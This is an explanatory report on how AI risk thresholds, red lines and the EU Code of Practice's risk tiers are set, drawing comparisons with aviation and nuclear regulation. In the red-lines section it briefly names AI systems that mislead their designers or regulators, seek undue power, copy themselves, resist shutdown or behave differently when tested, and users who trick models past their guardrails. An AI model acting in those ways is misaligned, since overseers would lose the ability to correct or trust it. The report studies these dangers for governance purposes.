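They want companies to derive their capability thresholds from a limit like this. A company, or preferably a regulator, decides how much risk is acceptable. The company then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk model should also show which safeguards would bring the risk back below the limit. The company can then keep testing models for abilities, as it does now. Before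 a release, it can also compare an estimate of the risk with the limit, in case the capability threshold is outdated or wrongly set.

Setting a limit on risk helps a company treat different dangers consistently. Suppose a company's threshold for biological weapons corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and its threshold for cyberattacks to a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally bad one. The company is neglecting the biological danger, but it can't see this if its thresholds only describe what models can do. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would reveal the mismatch even without a limit. The stronger argument for a limit is that it commits the company in advance. Once a model is finished, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable, however high it is. A limit also leaves the company free to choose its safeguards, which is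 useful while the technology is changing quickly.

A limit has to specify which harms count, over what period and compared with what. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When they replaced these with a single limit, they set it at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. An AI company that applies the same figure separately to three dangers accepts about three times that figure in total. A twelve-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but it could exclude harm from a biological weapon, which may take several years to develop.

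The baseline is harder to choose. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much risk AI adds. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But if each company leaves out of its own count the harm it expects competitors to cause anyway, they can all justify reckless behaviour by pointing to one another.

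Despite these arguments, they do not recommend requiring a company to halt whenever its estimate exceeds the limit, mainly because nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A strict rule would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and with this much uncertainty they could do so without making an obvious mistake. A partial remedy would be to ask different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent.

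Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company whose estimate exceeded the limit might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. But the company could keep a capability threshold that was too high by its own estimates, if the capability had large benefits or there were good reasons to distrust the estimates. This exception weakens the argument about commitment, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to distrust an unwelcome estimate. An advisory limit would be much more useful if a regulator with a veto also saw the estimate.

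### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight.

Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. European certification guidance explains that aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that failures in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all system failures is 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. The regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 1 in a billion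 for each.

A manufacturer can't test an aircraft for a billion hours, so its engineers calculate the risk from how its parts fail. For example, an aircraft might have a main hydraulic system and a backup, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit. But if one in every 100 failures of the main system also disables the backup, the aircraft loses both about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often. So the engineers need to know both how often each part fails and how one failure affects the other parts.

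*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety-critical industries, reports that US nuclear operators must keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the core-damage limit would expect one such accident per century. The containment building and other defences at these plants would have to prevent a large release in at least 99 of 100 core-damage accidents. The French limit for reactor failure is 1 in 100,000, ten times stricter than the US limit for core damage.

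The UK nuclear regulator has two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. The risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Engineers call this principle "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Critics find it vague and think it discourages innovation. For AI, it would at least give companies a reason to keep improving their safeguards after they had brought the risk below the upper limit.

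Many regulators also set stricter limits for larger accidents. They draw an F/N curve, which plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N. An industry meets the limit if its own curve stays below the regulator's. The Dutch nuclear limit for accidents with 10 × k deaths is a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/k², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. The last column shows what the limit would be if the regulator allowed the same expected number of deaths at every size of accident.

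| Deaths | Dutch limit per year | Limit with constant expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

The Dutch rule allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year from accidents that kill 10 people, but only a hundredth of that from accidents that kill 1,000. A government that did the same for AI would be strictest about the largest catastrophes, for which it would have the least evidence.

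Regulators set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, but a government doing this for AI would have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of 100,000. Maritime regulators tried to derive a limit from costs and benefits. They used revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applied the same ratio to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery may be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped make it.

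Airlines and nuclear operators can use such precise figures because they count flight-hours and reactor-years, know how often many of their parts fail, and have models that combine these failure rates. Inspectors also check their work, and US nuclear operators must update their safety analyses regularly. AI developers don't even have a settled unit of exposure, since the chance of harm could depend on the number of users, the number of copies of a model or the time that AI agents spend working unsupervised.

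### From a risk limit to required safeguards

Campos and Papadatos work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Campos and colleagues think that developers can begin to use the methods of these industries now. Their framework starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the developer would express it as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is practical, the developer can describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This is only an illustration, but it shows why people outside the company would want to see the number, since a 10 percent chance every year means a chance of about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one such attack in ten years.

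The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures how dangerous the model could be. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get past them each month. Each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of control. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs "security level 3" protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. Any two of the tolerance, the score and the safeguard determine the third. If the developer can't achieve the required control, it must stop development until it can.

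One pair is rarely enough, because protection against theft does not stop a paying customer from using the model for attacks. A model with the same score would also need good defences against misuse. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate control indicators for containment, which covers theft and escape, and for deployment. For the most capable models they add assurance, which is evidence that a model able to cause harm will not do so. They acknowledge that, as of early 2025, nobody had shown how to provide strong assurance for large language models.

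Experts would supply most of the numbers. A panel could judge which hacking tasks a model must be able to do to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large US company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test. Scores would have a real-world meaning that most benchmarks lack, but only if the panel was right. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that the link between abilities and risk remains difficult to quantify.

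Koessler and colleagues at GovAI and the SaferAI researchers agree that regulators should ultimately set the limit and that today's risk estimates are weak. The GovAI researchers therefore treat the limit as one consideration among several, whereas the SaferAI framework makes it binding. A binding limit can stop a release that an advisory one would let through. But if the estimates are wrong by a factor of 100, it could also block harmless models or allow dangerous ones, and the company's calculation would look equally precise in either case.

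### How far companies' frameworks contain such limits

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with the SaferAI proposal. They divided the proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They gave each company a score between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, for 780 scores in total. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. They read only the frameworks, reasoning that a system card may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a lasting commitment. They gave lower scores to phrases such as "may consider" than to firm promises.

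| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |
| Best practice on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

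The last row shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice of any company on each criterion. That score is 75 percent for governance but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the group that includes risk limits. Companies can therefore improve their governance mostly by copying one another, but they have few good examples to follow when setting a risk limit.

No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta scored highest on the criteria for defining a tolerance, with 22 percent. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both companies specify a magnitude of harm, but not how likely that harm may be. No company scored above 10 percent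 for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get round them may succeed.

The scores should be treated with caution. SaferAI based the criteria on its own proposal, so a low score partly means that a company chose a different approach. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. They checked whether companies had made commitments but did not judge the quality of those commitments, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5 percent. The finding about probabilities is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

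### Setting a limit without an accident record

The main objection to risk thresholds for AI is that there is no accident record to base them on. Participants in the summit discussion described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* pointed out that the risks of advanced AI systems are hard to estimate because the systems are new, change constantly and have so many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

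The reply is right that regulators can set limits for events too rare to count. If an industry has operated for n reactor-years without an accident, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance of an accident at a reactor is below about 3/n. To show that the yearly chance of a large release is below 1 in a million, the industry would need about 3 million reactor-years without one, and the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000. Nuclear engineers therefore had to calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, as aircraft engineers do.

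AI developers have much less evidence for calculating risk than nuclear engineers do. A valve fails by accident, but a person who wants to misuse a model looks for ways around its safeguards and may try again after each failure. A reactor also keeps roughly the same design for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. Even nuclear calculations can underestimate risk. The large releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima amount to about one per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the US limit, although neither plant was subject to US rules.

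The history of nuclear power also supports the reply less than it seems to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first issued its safety goals in 1983, about 25 years after the country's first commercial nuclear plant opened and four years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Behrens and Özcan find that several industries adopted limits surprisingly late, often only after an accident alarmed the public. For example, Congress passed a safety law for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. They want governments to act earlier with AI. These delays are a good reason to collect data and debate acceptable levels of risk now, but they do not show that the first estimates will be good enough to decide whether a company may release a model.

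The objection is weaker for some dangers than for others. Participants at the summit noted that cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks from autonomous AI are more novel. A company that estimates how much its model would add to losses from cybercrime can compare the result with past losses. It has no such record for an AI system that escapes human control. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at UC Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They would still set "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety.

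### Red lines

A strict red line avoids part of this problem. A government that forbids models capable of a certain attack does not need to know how likely the attack is. The government still has to decide which attacks are bad enough to justify the ban, and it gives up whatever good the forbidden models could have done.

Raman and colleagues at CLTC write that they do not explicitly draw red lines, but one of their recommendations comes close. They recommend setting some thresholds without regard to a model's guardrails, because users can trick models into bypassing nearly all of them or remove them by retraining the model. This argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. It is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off access.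 The researchers were also describing guardrails as they stood in early 2025, so the strength of the recommendation depends on how much guardrails have improved since.

They also want a wide margin of safety. A threshold for weapons might be set halfway to a human expert's ability, especially for open-weight models. More generally, they would set intolerable-risk thresholds at a "substantial" increase in risk, before the increase becomes "severe". But they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, which could cover anything from a small effect in a large trial to a major danger.

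The margin also depends on how a company interprets its results. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point rise in novices' success rate, and a trial finds a rise of 6 points with a confidence interval from 1 to 11. The estimated rise is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues would have the company run a larger trial before concluding that the model is below the threshold.

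In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries drew five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also ruled out systems that substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction and systems that act to gain undue power. Their fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other four. In its Shanghai statement of July 2025, the group recommended basing red lines on behaviour, taking into account both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

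The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers offered examples. The table sorts these examples, along with the IDAIS red lines and the main concerns of the CLTC report, by what they refer to.

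| Proposal | Abilities | Behaviours | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues (CLTC) | Help with weapons; cyberattacks | Deception; manipulation; acting without human oversight | High-impact uses, such as healthcare and lending, while the risk is very uncertain |
| IDAIS, Beijing | Self-copying and self-improvement; autonomous cyberattacks; help with weapons; misleading regulators | Seeking undue power | None |
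| Global Call (examples) | Self-replication; help with weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Continuing to run when people try to shut the system down | Control of nuclear launches; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance; undisclosed impersonation of humans |

Uses of AI are the easiest thing to ban outright. A government can forbid its armed forces to give an AI system control of nuclear launches without measuring how capable the system is, and better safeguards would not change the rule. Such a ban is hard to enforce because other governments can't easily see how a country runs its nuclear forces.

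Abilities are easier to test before release, but many are useful. A model that can break into computers can also help defenders find weaknesses in them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber capability, but if Astra could carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own, the IDAIS line would rule out the model even for defenders. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds based only on what a model could do can become too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

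The wording of an ability ban can also leave room for safeguards. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5 included the opinion that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Mythos 5 may therefore have crossed the IDAIS line on weapons if that line refers to the model itself, but may not have if it refers to the product customers use, with its filters in place. On the second reading, the line works like a capability threshold.

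Behaviour is the hardest to check in advance. A developer can find out whether a model can copy itself, but no number of tests can prove that it will never seek power, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

The best kind of limit may therefore depend on the danger. Raman and colleagues suggest that if trials can reliably measure how much a model helps with weapons, a strict capability threshold could halt development or release. For misinformation, which can do damage through many small effects, they would consider risk estimates alongside evidence of how models behave. Crossing a threshold based on both might lead to restrictions on particular uses or a requirement for better safeguards, while development continued.

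## Risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

A company that signs the European Union's Code of Practice sorts each of its most advanced models into tiers, mainly using capability thresholds, and then has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of the most advanced models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Broadly, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The rules on tiers are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

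### The AI Act's categories of use

The AI Act has older "tiers", which people often confuse with those in the Code. These tiers sort uses of AI and are usually called prohibited, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Chatbots are a limited-risk use, and the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Spam filters carry minimal risk, so the Act imposes almost no duties on the companies that make them.

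The AI Act's risk categories apply to uses, while the Code's tiers apply to models. One general-purpose model could power a spam filter, a chatbot and a recruitment tool at the same time, so it doesn't fit into a single category of use. A recruitment tool is a high-risk use even if its model has no weapons-related capabilities, and a harmless spam filter can run on a model in a company's top tier for weapons.

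### Commitment 4, step by step

Commitment 4 of the chapter covers how a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must first identify those risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

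A provider must define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. For any other risk, it may use a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable. For example, a provider worried about discrimination might set a limit on how differently its model treats equally qualified people from different groups.

The signatory must define its risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may also include model tendencies, risk estimates or other suitable measures. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

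Under this last requirement, a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one and say which further ability would worry it. Its framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require. For each risk with tiers, the company has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions.

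Suppose a provider defines three risk tiers for biological weapons. A tier 1 model can explain textbook biology, a tier 2 model can help a novice work out why an experiment with a known pathogen failed, and a tier 3 model can replace a specialist who designs new pathogens. If tests put the provider's latest model in tier 2, the provider must already have described the safeguards it would need for tier 3, which the model has not yet reached.

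The test result alone does not determine whether the provider may release the model. The provider also has to explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. In this example, it might accept a tier 2 model if no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests gets past its filters.

The provider must then leave a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests understate its abilities or people get around the safeguards. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 dangerous requests gets past the filters in tests, but that users of earlier models got past them three times as often as testers did. The provider should expect 3 in 2,000 to get through, or 1.5 in 1,000, which is above its limit. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but does not specify its size.

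The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of harm and take the estimate into account. The estimate can range from a table of percentages and damage in euros to a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". Readers cannot tell whether one company's "moderate" risk is larger than another's.

The provider may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds both each individual risk and the overall systemic risk acceptable. The Code has no formula for the overall risk, and capability tiers don't provide one. Tier 2 for biological weapons and tier 1 for cyberattacks can't be added together, so the provider needs some estimate of harm to combine them.

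If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. The provider in the example might improve its filters or offer help with pathogens only to vetted laboratories. It would then have to check whether the change had brought the expected rate below 1 in 1,000.

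The rule covers development and internal use as well as release. But the Code requires the full assessment only before a release and after certain later changes, so a model that a company keeps for its own staff may get only lighter checks.

The provider must report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. It must also describe its safety margins and the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, and the provider can release the model without the Office's approval.

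A provider can skip some duties, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model. The new model may qualify if it scores no higher than the older one on the relevant tests and the provider has no other reason to expect more risk. The older model can be one that was already on the market when the Commission published the chapter, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. In effect, the Code uses the models of early 2025 as a rough baseline for acceptable risk, although their developers never had to justify them under Commitment 4.

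### How the wording changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, used language close to that of the promise companies had made at Seoul. Signatories would sort dangerous capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark the point at which the risk would be intolerable without appropriate safeguards. The draft also asked whether a standard for such tiers was emerging, and whether "severity" would confuse readers who define risk as a combination of probability and severity.

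A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed them "risk tiers" and let companies define them in several ways, including by expected harm. Each company would have to name an unacceptable tier for every risk it identified and explain its choice. Where possible, the tiers would follow a fixed scale so that they could be compared across companies. Companies would also follow any AI Office guidance on which level of risk was unacceptable.

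The December draft also set numerical targets, including one that companies define an unacceptable tier for 100 percent of the risks they identified. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets and relied on stronger reporting commitments instead. It still committed signatories to keeping systemic risks "within acceptable levels". By July, the code had also dropped the compulsory unacceptable tier and the common scale.

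| | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, propensities and other sources of risk | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm, scale and type of use, or a combination | Capabilities, with other measures optional |
| Compulsory tier | Risk intolerable without safeguards | Risk unacceptable, potentially without safeguards | A tier the model has not reached |
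| Scale shared by companies | An open question | Where possible | Not required |
| Forecast | When a model will trigger the risk indicators | When a model will reach each remaining tier | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far |
| Role of benefits in the decision | A cost-benefit analysis could justify going ahead | Companies encouraged to consider benefits | No exception for benefits |

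The most important change is that the final text no longer requires an unacceptable tier. The December draft would have required a company to say in advance where it thought the risk became unacceptable, and outsiders could have held it to that. A company can now satisfy the requirement with a higher tier that only calls for more safeguards. The old requirement was weaker than it sounds, however, because a company could have defined a tier as unacceptable only if safeguards were absent, and then released the model with safeguards.

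Other changes made the Code stricter. The first draft would have let a company that presented a suitable cost-benefit analysis proceed with a model it had otherwise decided to stop, but the final text has no such exception. The December draft required a safety margin when a company argued that safeguards would make an unacceptable tier acceptable, whereas the final text requires one for every decision on whether a risk is acceptable.

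The list of compulsory risks also became shorter. Both 2024 drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination. In the final text, discrimination is one of many examples that companies consider when they look for further risks, so they don't necessarily have to define tiers for it.

### Tiers based on expected harm

In June 2025, a month before the final text, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposed a different basis for tiers. It defines them as categories based on expected harm, each with safeguards and other responses chosen in advance. The memo followed a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

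They argue that tiers force companies to work out what could go wrong and prepare for it. Tiers would also show the public how much risk it is accepting, which is hard to see from a list of a model's capabilities. If companies used a common standard, governments could assess their combined risk. For example, if ten companies each accept an independent 1 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one such accident is almost 10 percent a year, though each company's own report would show only 1 percent.

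Caputo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a matrix of probability and severity. For example, an 85 percent chance of relatively insignificant harm might be acceptable but a 95 percent chance unacceptable. For serious harm, a 1 percent chance might be acceptable but a 5 percent chance unacceptable. They say each category in the matrix should correspond to numbers.

Those numbers matter because expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The table shows the expected harm in each case if the insignificant harm has a size of 1 and the serious harm has a size of 50 or 1,000.

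| Chance of harm | Verdict in the example | Expected harm if serious harm is 50 times as bad | Expected harm if serious harm is 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% chance of insignificant harm | Acceptable | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 95% chance of insignificant harm | Unacceptable | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1% chance of serious harm | Acceptable | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5% chance of serious harm | Unacceptable | 2.5 | 50 |

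A single limit on expected harm gives all four verdicts only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the insignificant one (0.85 ÷ 0.05 = 17 and 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95). If it is 50 times as bad, for example, a limit of 0.9 works, counting the insignificant harm as 1. If it is 1,000 times as bad, no limit works, because the acceptable 1 percent chance of serious harm has an expected harm of 10, while the unacceptable 95 percent chance of insignificant harm has an expected harm of only 0.95.

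A disaster that kills thousands of people would be far more than 95 times as bad as a minor fraud, so the memo's example matrix would allow a higher probability of the disaster than a limit on expected harm would. The Dutch nuclear rule, by contrast, allows less expected harm from larger accidents. The memo's percentages are only an illustration, but a regulator using a matrix like this one would need to put numbers on the harms before choosing the percentages. Like any limit on risk, the matrix would also need to specify the time period it covers.

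Caputo and colleagues do not think this approach suits every risk yet. They suggest it may suit cybersecurity, which has established methods and a record of past attacks, and where minor harms from AI will probably appear before major ones. They think the severity of a loss of control is much harder to estimate, and that damage to fundamental rights may be impossible to express in numbers. Where numerical estimates are not workable, they recommend tiers based on scenarios. The top tier would be the complete scenario, such as a cyberattack that blacks out a city, and lower tiers would be parts of it, such as a break-in at the power company. They would use tiers based on capability only where scenarios are not workable either.

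### Two meanings of "tier"

The Code reverses this preference. It requires tiers to be based on capabilities and allows risk estimates as an optional addition. Yet its glossary says that a tier corresponds to "a certain level of systemic risk". The drafters had explained in December 2024 that capabilities are not risks in themselves. A capability tier corresponds to a fixed level of risk only as long as the attackers, the safeguards and the number of people with access stay the same.

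Suppose someone publishes a reliable way around a model's filters. The model's abilities have not changed, so it stays in the same capability tier. Under the memo's definition, however, it could move up a tier because the expected harm has increased. Better filters could move it back down. A reader told that a model is "in tier 2" therefore needs to know which kind of tier the company uses and whether the company has already counted the safeguards.

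Tiers based on ability have the advantage that a company can't lower its model's tier by overestimating its filters. These tiers leave out how well the safeguards work and how much harm the company expects, but the Code requires the company to consider both when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company must also update its report to the AI Office if a serious incident or other new evidence materially undermines its argument. A company that takes these steps seriously could reach much the same decision as one that uses the memo's tiers, but outsiders who know only the model's tier would learn much less about the danger than they would from the memo's tier.

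### How companies' levels fit the Code

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and each already had capability levels in its own safety framework. These levels would meet some of the Code's conditions for risk tiers more easily than others.

Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons fit the Code's criteria for tiers fairly well. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 at release as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so CB-2 could serve as the tier not yet reached. It is less clear that CB-2 is measurable, since Anthropic had to rely on judgement rather than a test score. The Code does not define "measurable". CB-2 satisfies the condition if expert judgement counts as a measurement, but probably does not if a tier needs a score or another result that other people can reproduce.

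Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. The Code places this danger under loss of control and requires tiers to refer to what models can do. But the pace of AI progress can also trigger the threshold, and Anthropic declared it met in November 2026 partly because of what it expected from future models. The Code would allow the pace of progress as an additional measure, but not as the only one.

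Astra has reached Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI used the same levels as its tiers under the Code, it would have to add one above Critical for cyberattacks, because there must be a tier that the model has not reached.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but its Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code may also explain this difference, since signatories must define tiers for that risk.

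Google DeepMind's level for help with weapons comes closest to the Oxford Martin definition, because it refers to expected harm as well as capability. The Code allows companies to add such risk estimates to a capability tier.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The main legal criticism of the Code is that providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and so largely decide what their duty to mitigate systemic risk requires. The AI Act defines systemic risk, and the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, so a provider can't declare that biological weapons are outside its responsibility. But the Code does not say how much of any risk is too much. Two providers with equally dangerous models could both follow the Code even if one released its model and the other held its model back.

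Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and the public should decide how much risk society accepts from AI. They worry that competition will push companies to cut corners, especially with the most advanced models, which are also the most dangerous. The Code's definitions partly support this worry. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept among themselves as the best. Signatories often have to go beyond that to the "state of the art", which includes outside research, but even with better assessment methods, a company would still have to decide how many deaths to risk.

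The usual reply is that the science is not ready for fixed figures. In November 2024 the drafters knew of no established standard, and a month later they warned that a fixed list of safeguards could become outdated or even harmful. Caputo and colleagues want governments to make the final choice, but they also call the science immature and accept that estimates for some risks are too uncertain to use. If the Commission had set an acceptable probability for loss of control in 2025, it would have had little evidence for preferring 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and companies would have had no reliable way to show that they met either figure.

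This is a good reason to leave out a number, but it does not explain why the final text also leaves out the unacceptable tier. The December draft did not require a number for that tier and let each company describe it in its own terms, as long as the company gave its reasons. The common scale applied only "where possible", so it would not have forced companies to make comparisons that the science could not support. Restoring these two requirements would leave most of the judgement with companies but make that judgement easier to see and challenge.

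The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission could find a company's criteria too weak even if the company had completed every step. The Commission could also use AI Office guidance to say which risks are unacceptable, since companies must interpret the Code in line with that guidance.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. It is also best placed to compare companies' tiers, because signatories must give the AI Office their complete frameworks within five business days of adopting them. The public may see only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But comparing the frameworks takes specialist staff. When the Commission published the chapter, the experts who drafted it called for the AI Office's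 safety unit to grow to 100 people and for the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years.

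## Deployment criteria: the view that what counts is the risk left after safeguards

Whether a developer may release a model with a dangerous ability depends partly on the safeguards in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two thresholds, which developers apply in sequence. A model crosses an "enabling capability threshold" when it gains an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the model were released without more safeguards. The developer then uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to judge whether it can safely proceed with training or deployment once those safeguards are in place.

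For a model that can help a novice grow a pathogen, the second threshold depends on how often users get past the filters, who will have access, and how well public health authorities could contain an outbreak. Signatories of the EU Code make a similar decision when they apply their acceptance criteria.

The argument for basing the decisive threshold on remaining risk is that people outside the company bear that risk. A model that runs behind filters on the developer's servers poses a very different danger from a copy that anyone can download, yet both fall on the same side of a capability threshold. Testing for remaining risk also helps keep useful abilities available. If a developer can block weapons work and still allow the drug research that the Forum mentions, withholding the model prevents little harm and gives up large benefits.

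The drawback is that the developer needs evidence about its safeguards, which goes out of date as attackers find ways around them.

### The tests companies apply

The table gives each company's test for going ahead. The Forum collected the wording for OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft in June 2025, and Meta's wording dates from 2026.

| Company | Test | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Results for each safeguard, compared with a level of effectiveness that OpenAI chooses |
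| Amazon | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" | For example, that malicious users can't reliably get at the dangerous ability |
| Microsoft | Measures "effectively reduce potential harms" | Tests before release |
| Meta | Mitigations bring the risk down to that of a model rated moderate or lower | That the model could no longer contribute substantially to a catastrophe |

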